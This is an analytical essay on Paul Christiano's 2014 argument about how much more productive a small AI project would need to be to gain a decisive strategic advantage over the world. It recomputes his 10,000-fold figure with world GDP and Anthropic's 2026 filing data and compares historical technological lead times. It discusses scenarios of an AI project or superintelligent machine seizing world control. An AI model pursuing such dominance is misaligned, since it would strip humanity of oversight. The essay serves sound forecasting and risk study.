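# How much more productive would a small AI team have to be to outcompete the rest of the world?

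## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether a single organisation could build a system so far ahead of all others that it would end up in control of the world. In October 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the sceptical case. He argued that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate everyone else, because the rest of the world is much larger and keeps doing its own research. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

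Christiano's argument is about 250 words long. He wrote it as a guest note, headed "Another view", for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Grace was leading an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, scheduled weekly posts from 15 September, and the seventh, on 28 October, dealt with chapter 5. Grace works on forecasting, and episode *10* (2021) of the podcast AXRP is an interview with her that covers her surveys of AI researchers and her data on how fast AI tends to progress.

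Christiano's note is short, and he didn't include a calculation for the figure of 10,000 or a probability for "unlikely". He explained some of what he meant in the comments under the post, and more in later essays.

### Bostrom's question

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project will get to dictate the future. A project here is the organisation that builds an AI system, including its staff, money and computers. It may be a firm, a state programme or a handful of people. Bostrom considers whether some project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether that project will then use the advantage to form a singleton.

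Grace condenses Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage to "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project might have such an advantage and not use it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a group of humans to use it.

If a small project outcompeted the rest of the world, the result would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could therefore solve all major problems of global coordination, such as arms races. The concept is deliberately broad, and could include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent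 machine or a moral code that everyone came to follow and enforce. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. Christiano's argument concerns only the case in which a small project forms one by itself, before anyone else does.

How likely that route is depends heavily on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Grace's post of the week before, *Superintelligence 6*, gives the simple equation behind his expectations:

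rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise once AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and attention, and then because the system passes what he calls the crossover, after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. He also expects recalcitrance to fall, so he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

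Grace doubted that a project would easily reach the crossover. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to have much effect. Such feedback loops would matter only if a company's own products supplied most of what the company uses to make them.

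The faster the takeoff, the larger the lead in capability that a given lead in time produces. If the leading project goes from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a week and its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival reaches human level. If the transition takes thirty years, a six-month lead makes little difference. Bostrom reads the historical record as showing that leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. He adds that even if two takeoffs overlap, a leader whose progress is accelerating may be far ahead by the time it reaches superintelligence.

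Bostrom argues that the winning project need not be large. If researchers publish most of the necessary insights, a small team might put the last pieces together. Governments could easily watch a very large project, but they might never notice a small one that was secret from the start. The economist Robin Hanson describes the extreme case in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*: a small team with a small AI system, both tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and the system quickly becomes vastly more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Hanson had argued at length against this scenario, known in slang as "foom", with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known proponent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as inheriting the "gradualist torch" from Hanson.

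### The steps of the argument

Christiano's reasoning can go into five steps:

1. New technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition.
2. A small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technological advantage outweighs its smaller size.
3. A small group's lead therefore gives it a decisive strategic advantage only if the lead amounts to a very large gain in productivity.
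4. For a team with a billion-dollar budget, the gain would have to be something like 10,000-fold.
5. A jump of that size is conceivable but unlikely.

The argument presumes that inventions normally spread, so anyone who expects AI to give a small group control of the world has to explain why AI is an unusual technology. Christiano took Bostrom's main explanation to be an abrupt rise in productivity. He allowed that other peculiarities of AI might lead to the same outcome, but thought that nobody had yet explored them in enough depth to persuade a sceptic.

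Christiano argues that technologies spread for commercial reasons. A technology is useful in proportion to the scale at which its owner can deploy it, and a small owner can deploy it on a large scale only by selling or leasing it to others. Grace gave the example of the inventor of writing, who could reasonably have thought it would let him seize power alone, but would probably still have been wrong to hoard it. In war, a sale may strengthen an enemy, but Christiano still expected allies to share their technology until at most a handful of factions remained. The relevant evidence is the record of diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, imitation, movement of staff or theft, and in particular how quickly rivals have matched the leading AI systems. However, Bostrom had argued in 2005 that a project with a decisive lead could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially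 in the technologies its security depended on.

The comparison of research speeds rests partly on simple proportion. A team with a thousandth of the world's researchers, each a hundred times as productive as the rest, does about a tenth as much research as everyone else together. Grace added in the comments that most of the improvement in a project's system before the crossover comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast as the project. The weak point is the assumption that each side uses only its own research. A leader that reads everything its rivals publish, and publishes nothing, can do less research than they do and still know more. Whether that can last depends on how well the project keeps secrets and how long it can fund itself without selling anything.

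The rest of the argument uses one quantity, the productivity multiplier, which is how many times more a project produces per dollar of input than the rest of the world does. The required multiplier is the value at which the project's output reaches a stated share of the total it is compared with. To judge whether a lead of six months or two years is large enough, we have to convert it into a multiplier, and the conversion depends on how fast capability is growing at the time.

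Christiano describes a "jump", but Grace's notes to the same post list several ways a gap could open. One project might advance abruptly. Progress might be so fast everywhere that a short lead is worth as much as a jump. Or one project might grow faster than the others for a while, though Grace thought this was also a bit like a jump, since something very valuable must have changed when the faster growth began.

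By 2019 the sceptical view had become a standard reply to Bostrom. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reported hearing it several times and answered it with an analogy to historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He argued that one faction might still pull decisively ahead in a soft takeoff, by which he meant roughly that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he concluded that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* along with an improved version. The 2019 essay alone is therefore poor evidence against the sceptical view, although the retraction does not fully restore that view.

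The figure of 10,000 is the most quotable part of the note and the least precise. It comes from comparing a billion dollars with the output of the world, and "outcompete" could mean several things there. When a commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that a project need not command half the world's output to dominate the world, Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with only "a modest fraction of total output", and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. So the figure is closer to an order-of-magnitude estimate for becoming a serious contender, and he did not intend it as the point at which the team overtakes everyone else combined.

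The 2014 note offers hardly any support for its judgement that the jump is unlikely, beyond how technologies usually progress. Grace quoted Hanson, who said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. This is one man's experience, and it ended around 1993. Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. On his argument, that version will already have transformed the world, and the step up from it will be small. Two kinds of evidence could test whether the jump is unlikely: how often past technologies have jumped far above their earlier trend, and whether AI that helps to build AI behaves differently from those technologies.

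*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano thought a fast takeoff unlikely but still gave it about one chance in three. By then he was using his own definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known. The one-in-three figure is not the chance that a billion-dollar team makes a 10,000-fold jump, since growth could accelerate that suddenly with many firms and countries sharing in it.

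### What Christiano does not deny

The argument sets no limit on what AI can do. Grace's first note was that all the copies of an AI program together might be worth more than the joint efforts of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society would control different copies. She called this the usual outcome for technological developments. The company that made the program might, for example, sell many organisations versions modified for their own goals. Christiano expected AI to speed up growth across the economy and bring great military capabilities before the most powerful systems existed.

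He does not rule out domination by a state. His first step has an exception for countries and coalitions at war, and a large country starts with a much bigger share of the world's output than a billion-dollar team, so it needs a far smaller gain. One commenter on the 2014 post proposed the Manhattan Project as a counterexample, arguing that the United States could have used its early monopoly of the atom bomb to dominate the world. Grace found this plausible, but pointed out that the United States was a large fraction of the world and that any small group within the project would have had a hard time doing the same.

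Much of the later debate is about states. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces related ideas in the writings of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who speaks of "robust military superiority" for the United States, and of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers how China would view an American lead in artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that a small initial lead could widen rapidly once one side had automated AI research, and that the gap in capabilities is what matters, so a one-week head start would not be decisive by itself. These claims are compatible with Christiano's view of small teams.

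Christiano made his largest concession in his reply to diegocaleiro. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He also described how this could happen without any project becoming better at what it does. The world might abruptly discover that one kind of resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, was worth far more than anyone had thought. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90% of them. A slow revaluation would matter little because others would have time to buy in. Christiano thought a sudden one was not too likely, and that clearer communication and decision-making could make it substantially less so. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

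## Calculating the required productivity gap

We can rebuild Christiano's figure of 10,000 from what the team spends and what everyone else produces. Let B be the project's budget for a year, W the output of the rest of the world in the same year, and M the productivity multiplier. If everyone else gets a dollar of output from each dollar of input, the project gets M dollars, and it produces MB altogether. Its share s of everything produced is then

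s = MB / (MB + W)

Solving for M gives the required multiplier:

M = [s / (1 − s)] × W / B

The part in square brackets depends only on the target. It is 1/9 if the project aims for a tenth of all output, 1 for half and 9 for nine-tenths, so raising the target from a tenth to a half makes the required multiplier nine times as large. W/B is the size of the rest of the world relative to the project, so doubling the project's budget halves the required multiplier even if nobody becomes more productive.

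### A billion-dollar team in 2014

The FRED table *Gross Domestic Product for World*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the World Bank's estimate of world output in 2014 as $79.9 trillion. For a team that spends $1 billion a year, W/B, the ratio of world output to the team's budget, is about 80,000. The team would have to multiply its productivity by that much to reach parity, where it produces as much as everyone else combined. A 10,000-fold increase would give it an output of $10 trillion, about 11% of the new total.

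So a 10,000-fold increase is about an eighth of what the team would need to out-produce everyone else, which fits the "modest fraction" in Christiano's reply under Grace's post. His comparison of a 1,000-fold increase with the world's militaries is also roughly right, to within a factor of two. With that increase the team would produce $1 trillion, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put world military spending in 2014 at about $1.8 trillion. Matching that spending would have taken an increase of about 1,800-fold.

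10,000 is roughly midway between 1,800 and 80,000 on a logarithmic scale. Christiano did not say that he chose it this way, but it is a sensible round number for a team with more spending power than the world's armed forces and much less than the world economy.

The estimate of world output is itself uncertain by several per cent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the 2014 figure at $77.2 trillion. Conversable Economist's *World GDP is Falling* (2015) pointed out that the IMF's total then fell 4.9% in a single year, almost as much as in the 2009 recession, though it seemed implausible that the world had just been through another one. The totals are in dollars at market exchange rates, so they shrink whenever the dollar rises against other currencies.

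Economists can avoid this by valuing goods at common prices across countries, a method called purchasing power parity. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output for 2026 at $222.8 trillion on this basis and $126.3 trillion at market rates. The choice therefore changes every required multiplier by a factor of about 1.8, which is small enough to accept in an argument about orders of magnitude. Market rates suit a project that buys its computers on the world market, while purchasing power parity is a better measure of how much the world produces.

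The period the billion dollars covers matters more, and Christiano did not specify one. World output is a yearly figure. If the team's billion dollars has to last five years, it spends $200 million a year and needs a 400,000-fold productivity gain to match it.

### A leading company in 2026

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator to prepare for selling shares to the public. This made Anthropic the best-documented of the leading AI companies. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

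Anthropic spent far less in the first half of 2026 than the $97 billion implied by adding its revenue and net loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside that revenue, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* traces $72.4 billion of the loss to a non-cash charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes and similar instruments to investors, and the value of what it owed on them rose with the company's valuation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand.

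The operating loss is a much better guide because it excludes that charge. It was $693 million for the half-year on revenue of $16,286 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. If the company spends at the same rate for the rest of the year, its 2026 budget will be $34 billion. The same calculation for 2025 gives $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The 2025 figure is more reliable because auditors must check the full-year accounts in such a filing but not the half-year ones, and because the 2026 figure is extrapolated from half a year. The more recent numbers are for revenue only. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* cites a Business Insider report that Anthropic told prospective investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, a figure that is not among the results in the public filing.

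Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at slightly over $128 trillion, based on the IMF's October forecasts. The table below applies the formula to Anthropic's operating costs since 2023, using the IMF's April figures for world output in the earlier years. The last column shows the productivity gain the company would need to produce 11% of world output, the share that a 10,000-fold gain would have given Christiano's team in 2014.

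| Year | Operating costs | World output | Multiplier for parity | Multiplier for an 11% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $0.59 billion | $107.2 trillion | 181,000 | 22,700 |
| 2024 | $3.4 billion | $111.6 trillion | 33,200 | 4,150 |
| 2025 | $12.6 billion | $118.2 trillion | 9,300 | 1,170 |
| 2026 (first half doubled) | $34.0 billion | $128 trillion | 3,800 | 470 |

In 2023 Anthropic was smaller than the team Christiano described. Three years later, the productivity multiplier it needs to match the rest of the world has fallen by a factor of almost 50. The fall is due entirely to Anthropic's larger budget, and growth in world output made it slightly smaller than it would otherwise have been.

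The multiplier may keep falling. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the equipment. At a budget of $100 billion, the company would need a multiplier of about 1,280 for parity and about 160 for an 11% share. But the $103 billion is a projection, and it is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK gives a more cautious figure, again from Business Insider, of at least $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum commitments through June 2030. Spread over four years, that is about $66 billion a year, which gives a parity multiplier of around 1,900.

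A team with a billion dollars a year would now need a 128,000-fold productivity gain for parity and a 16,000-fold gain for an 11% share, both 60% more than in 2014. Christiano's claim about small teams is therefore somewhat stronger now, but the leading organisations are no longer small. The figure of 10,000 is for an organisation about a thirtieth the size of a company like Anthropic, so it does not apply to such a company.

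A company with a budget of $34 billion also depends on its suppliers and customers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and it warned investors that its revenue depends heavily on a relatively small number of customers and sales channels. The lower multiplier applies only as long as those suppliers and customers keep dealing with the company. Bostrom's small project that no government notices would not have these dependencies, but it would need a productivity gain in the tens of thousands.

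A state would need a far smaller productivity multiplier than any company. Voronoi puts American output in 2026 at $32.6 trillion and Chinese output at $21.6 trillion. The United States as a whole would have to become 2.9 times as productive to match the rest of the world, and China 4.9 times.

### Other totals to compare with

World output is the largest total a project could try to match, but most of it is things like food, housing and haircuts, which have little to do with a contest over AI. The required multiplier drops quickly as the comparison narrows. The next table assumes that the world spends 2% of its output on all research and development (R&D), and that military spending in 2026 is the same share of output as in 2014, about 2.3%. The shares in the last two rows are illustrative.

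| Total to match | What the project puts in | Required multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output, 2014: $79.9 trillion | $1 billion | 80,000 |
| World output, 2026: $128 trillion | $34 billion | 3,800 |
| Military spending, 2014: $1.8 trillion | $1 billion | 1,800 |
| Military spending, 2026: $2.9 trillion | $34 billion | 87 |
| All R&D, 2014: $1.6 trillion | $1 billion | 1,600 |
| All R&D, 2026: $2.6 trillion | $34 billion | 75 |
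| Everyone else's AI R&D | a tenth of the world's AI R&D | 9 |
| Everyone else's AI computing power | a fifth of the world's AI computing power | 4 |

A project that matched the world's military spending could pay for as many soldiers and weapons as all the armed forces together buy in a year, but it would still have to acquire them. The armed forces already own equipment accumulated over decades, and Christiano pointed out that war requires large investments in people and machines. Sellers might also refuse to deal with a company that had begun to raise an army. However, the comparison treats all the world's militaries as one opponent, though they spend much of their money preparing to fight each other. There is a separate dispute about whether a project needs to match others' output to dominate them.

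The R&D comparison is more relevant to the second step of Christiano's argument, which concerns the speed of research. His figure of 10,000 makes sense only as a comparison with the output of the whole economy. With a multiplier of 75, or 9 if only AI research counts, a project could pass the second step's test by out-researching the rest of the world and still produce a tiny share of the world's goods. To treat this as a decisive advantage, we would need a further reason to think that the project could turn its research lead into power before others caught up.

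The multiplier of 75 is also too low if the project has to spend money on anything other than research, as Anthropic does. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at most $640 million on free access to its models. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The company could have raised its research computing by about half by turning away every user, but it would have lost the revenue that covers nearly all of its costs.

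At that rate the company spends about $12 billion a year on computing for research, which would be a tenth of the world's AI R&D spending if the total were $120 billion. The total depends heavily on what counts as AI research. If it were $240 billion, the company's share would be a twentieth and the required multiplier would be 19.

The formula can use computing power instead of dollars. A project with a fifth of the world's AI chips matches the other four-fifths if it gets four times as much out of each chip, for instance through better algorithms. A fourfold gain is much more plausible than the 10,000-fold jump that Christiano described as conceivable but unlikely. But it would only give the project parity in effective computing power. We can infer little from that about how much better the resulting AI would be, or whether rivals would get the same algorithms a few months later.

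The calculation also adds all the rivals together. If four other projects each have a fifth of the chips and keep their results secret from one another, they duplicate much of their work, and the leader may only have to beat the best of them. If they publish everything, each can use the others' results, so adding them together is more accurate. Christiano's argument relies on the rest of the world pooling its research to some extent, at least through trade and publication.

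In the last row, the company needs a multiplier of about 90,000 to go from 0.01% to 90% of the world's resources. In Christiano's scenario of a sudden revaluation of AI research capacity, a change in prices supplies the whole multiplier. However, the company's share of the world's wealth cannot rise above its share of the resource that has become valuable, so to end up with 90% of everything, it must already own at least 90% of the world's AI research capacity. A company with a fifth of the capacity would end up with at most a fifth of the wealth, unless it also used its capacity more productively than the other owners did. Christiano's scenario therefore needs a resource that is both cheap and highly concentrated before the revaluation, and AI computing power in 2026 is not cheap.

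### What the formula assumes

The multiplier in the formula is a gain in output per dollar, but people often describe the effect of AI as a gain in output per worker, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the billion-dollar team of 2014 had 2,000 members and spent $500,000 on each, including their computers. The world's roughly 3 billion workers produced an average of about $27,000 each. Even with a multiplier of 1, each team member would have to produce 19 times as much as the average worker to cover costs. With a multiplier of 10,000, each would produce 190,000 times as much.

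A company can therefore multiply its output per worker by buying each worker more machines, without becoming more productive in the sense that matters here. More than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026 went to computing and infrastructure. If AI made the engineers at such a company ten times as productive, the company's multiplier would not necessarily be tenfold, because the engineers are only part of the cost and the AI that helps them is another.

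A similar mistake is to treat a project's productivity at the margin, or in its best line of business, as its average over everything it does. Anthropic took in almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving customers, but about 96 cents per dollar of total operating costs, which include developing the models. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold, from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Even after this fast growth, the company takes in roughly what it spends, as many ordinary businesses do, so in this crude accounting its multiplier is close to 1, against the 3,800 it needs for parity.

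Revenue is a poor measure of output, though, because customers may get far more value from a product than they pay for it. Prices also fall as output grows, whereas the formula assumes that a project that makes 10,000 times as much can sell it all at the old price. Suppose that each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%. Revenue then grows only with the square root of the quantity sold, so the project would have to produce 100 million times as much to raise its revenue 10,000-fold. If each 1% cut raises sales by 5%, it would have to produce 100,000 times as much. If sales rise by 1% or less, no increase in production raises revenue at all. Prices per task are already falling: Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that price, a company must sell two-thirds more tasks to keep the same revenue.

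A project can soften this problem by selling many different products, so that it doesn't flood any one market, or by using what it makes. The commenter diegocaleiro observed that if he became 10,000 times better at building houses and built one only for himself, the local economy would not grow, since economists count only what people trade. He compared a superintelligent system to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders cannot see. A project that used its best AI to design chips and better AI for its own use could become enormously productive long before its share of measured world output showed it. Any calculation in dollars of output can therefore understate a project's productivity, which weakens the sceptic's case.

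The formula holds W fixed, so it assumes that the rest of the world carries on as before while one project becomes thousands of times more productive. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the usual economic view, in which "rivals can invest, imitate, and reallocate resources" and early leads tend to erode. If the rest of the world doubled its own productivity by copying or buying the new technology, the project would need twice the gain over its starting point. For Anthropic, that would be 7,500-fold instead of 3,800-fold. A project that funds itself by selling AI to the public causes some of this increase, because customers generally buy the AI expecting it to make them more productive.

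B can also change. A project that could show a hundredfold advantage would have no trouble finding investors, and it could reinvest its own output. With a budget of $34 billion and a multiplier of 100, it would produce $3.4 trillion in the first year. If it could reinvest all of that with the same multiplier, it would produce $340 trillion in the second, well over twice the world's present output. On these assumptions, a project with a multiplier of 100 would reach the world's present output only one year later than a project with a multiplier of 3,800.

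The difficulty is with "at the same rate", because nobody can buy $3.4 trillion worth of AI chips in a year. The factories to make them do not exist. Even at its present size, Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as it told investors, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. An extra dollar would bring in much less than the average dollar until the chip industry, the power supply and everything else the project buys had grown as well. How fast they could grow matters even more for a country than for a company, because the country needs such a small gain to begin with. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this question for the country that leads in AI.

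## How long technological leads have lasted

A required multiplier measures how far ahead a project has to be, but historians and economists have mostly measured how long the leader stayed ahead. This lead time is the interval between when the first project reaches a capability and when the next one does. Bostrom put it at a few months to a few years for strategically important projects. Unless a team can become thousands of times more productive in one jump, it has only its lead time to build up that advantage.

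### Bombs, rockets and spacecraft

Bostrom based his estimate on six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he lists in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. He chose technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons. The table below shows the gaps he gives. Where a single event marks the achievement, it also includes fuller dates for the first two countries.

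| Capability | First | Second | Gap | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 months | UK, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 36 months | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
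| Intercontinental missile in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | UK, 1968 (bought from the US) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | UK, 1979 |

In three of the six races, the second country took four months or less, and in the other three it took between three and five years. These gaps fit Bostrom's range of "a few months to a few years", but none was close to the average of 26 months or the median of 20.

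The gaps also depend heavily on what counts as an equivalent capability, as Bostrom warns in a note. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, only nine months after the first American fusion bomb. Bostrom's table gives 1953 as the Soviet year, but his gap of 36 months runs to 1955, when the Soviets tested a true fusion bomb. The American spaceflight of May 1961 was a 15-minute suborbital flight, while Yuri Gagarin had gone into orbit. John Glenn became the first American in orbit in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. For long-range missiles, the choice of milestone changes which country was first. The Americans had one in service first, but the Soviets had flown one over its full range in August 1957, 15 months before the Americans did. Using these three alternative dates lowers the median gap from 20 months to about 12.

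The third country usually came much later, taking five to nine years in most of the races and 42 years in human spaceflight. So for long periods only two powers had the technology, which is close to what Christiano expected to happen in wartime.

Bostrom's selection leaves out the longest leads, because he picked technologies that the trailing country eventually mastered. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. It put the F-117 stealth aircraft into service in 1983, and China became the next country to field a stealth aircraft of its own design in 2017. The Moon example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union gave up its landing programme in the 1970s after repeated rocket failures. A rival that thought its survival was at stake would probably have kept trying.

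These races could overestimate or underestimate how long a lead in AI would last. A country that knew how to build a fission bomb still needed years to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI project needs a great many chips, but it has no equivalent of plutonium. On the other hand, spies gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American bomb, which probably shortened the gap. When Grace asked her reading group how useful bombs and space projects were for picturing AI, the commenter diegocaleiro thought bombs were the better guide because space projects were mostly for display. The choice makes a big difference to the estimate, since the average gap is 37 months for the four weapons races in the table and two and a half months for the two space races.

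Every contestant was also a superpower, and there were only two of them. A billion-dollar team would probably have more rivals than that. Bostrom points out that the expected gap between first and second shrinks as the number of competitors grows, but only slowly. Suppose that each project's finishing time is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The average gap between the first two to finish is then:

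- 1.13σ with two projects
- 0.67σ with five
- 0.54σ with ten
- 0.36σ with a hundred

If we treat the superpowers as two equal projects, their average gap of 26 months implies that σ is about 23 months. With ten such projects, the leader would be ahead of the runner-up by about a year on average, and with a hundred, by about eight months. Real projects are neither equal nor independent. Copying shortens the gap, and it grows if the leader consistently has better staff or more money.

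Bostrom also thinks there is a limit to how short the average lead can get. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter on Grace's post, didn't see why switching would take so long, since a rival with access to the leader's code could just run it. Daniel Filan replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. Another commenter noted that Bostrom had written about monitoring a project, which is not the same as having its code.

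Technological leads have become much shorter over the long run. Bostrom's examples include silk, which China kept to itself for more than two thousand years, and porcelain, which Europeans learned to make in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. He attributes the change to knowledge spreading faster around the world.

### Commercial products

Technological leads in ordinary business also became shorter during the twentieth century. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the American economy. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

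This is roughly a tenfold fall in 80 years, or a halving every 24 years. If the fall had continued at that rate, the average would be about ten months today. But I would not put much weight on that estimate, because it is extrapolated across forty years from a sample of 46 products.

The date when a competitor enters is also only a rough guide to how long the leader stays ahead. The competitor may start with an inferior product, so the leader's advantage outlasts its monopoly. Or it may stay out of the market for years because there is too little money to be made, which could explain some of the very long intervals around 1900. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on early entrants, likewise finds that competitors seem to respond faster than they once did. It adds that studies differ in whether "first" means first with a technology, with a product or in developing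 a market. The distinction matters in AI, where Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

A competitor usually learns about a new technology well before it can sell its own version. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a study of how fast information leaks from firms, based on data from 100 American companies. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

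A firm can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study in which he and his colleagues measured the cost and time of legal imitation. They collected data on 48 new products from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates by the firm that had introduced the product.

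On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. These figures cover everything from applied research to the start of sales, including the factory and marketing. But for about half of the products, the cost ratio was below 40% or above 90%, and the time ratio was below 40% or above 100%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had years of specialised experience with related products, which a rival couldn't get from the patents.

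The time ratio is not itself a lead time, because the lead also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose the innovator takes a time T to develop the product, and the imitator starts d later and takes rT. Then

lead time = d + rT − T = d − (1 − r)T

For a product that needs three years of development, with r at 0.7, the lead lasts 25 months if the imitator waits until the product is on sale, which makes d 36 months. If the imitator starts as soon as it hears of the innovator's decision, d is 12 to 18 months and the lead lasts one to seven months. That estimate is probably too low, because an imitator that starts so early has no finished product to copy and may save little time. If it saves none, r is 1 and the lead equals d, or 12 to 18 months. All of these results are in or near Bostrom's range, even though they come from ordinary industrial products.

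Patents often did little to lengthen the lead. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years of their introduction. The median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. Firms believed that patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Patents raised imitation costs most for drugs, by about 30%, compared with about 7% in electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

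The economist F. M. Scherer notes that a firm can more easily hide a process that cuts its costs than a product it sells. An AI system that a project used only for its own research would be a process, so rivals might take longer to copy it than a chatbot that anyone can use.

Scherer also cites a 1987 survey by Richard Levin and colleagues on the cost of duplicating a major new product that had no patent. In 86% of the industries they covered, duplication cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. If the same is true of AI, a rival to a project that spent $10 billion on research would usually need more than $5 billion, which few organisations have to spend. Scherer says that in some industries, such as airliners, an imitator may have to spend as much and take as long as the first firm did.

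### Adoption across countries

Economists who study how technologies spread between countries have found much longer lags. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. If this lag were a lead time, a leader would have decades to exploit its advantage.

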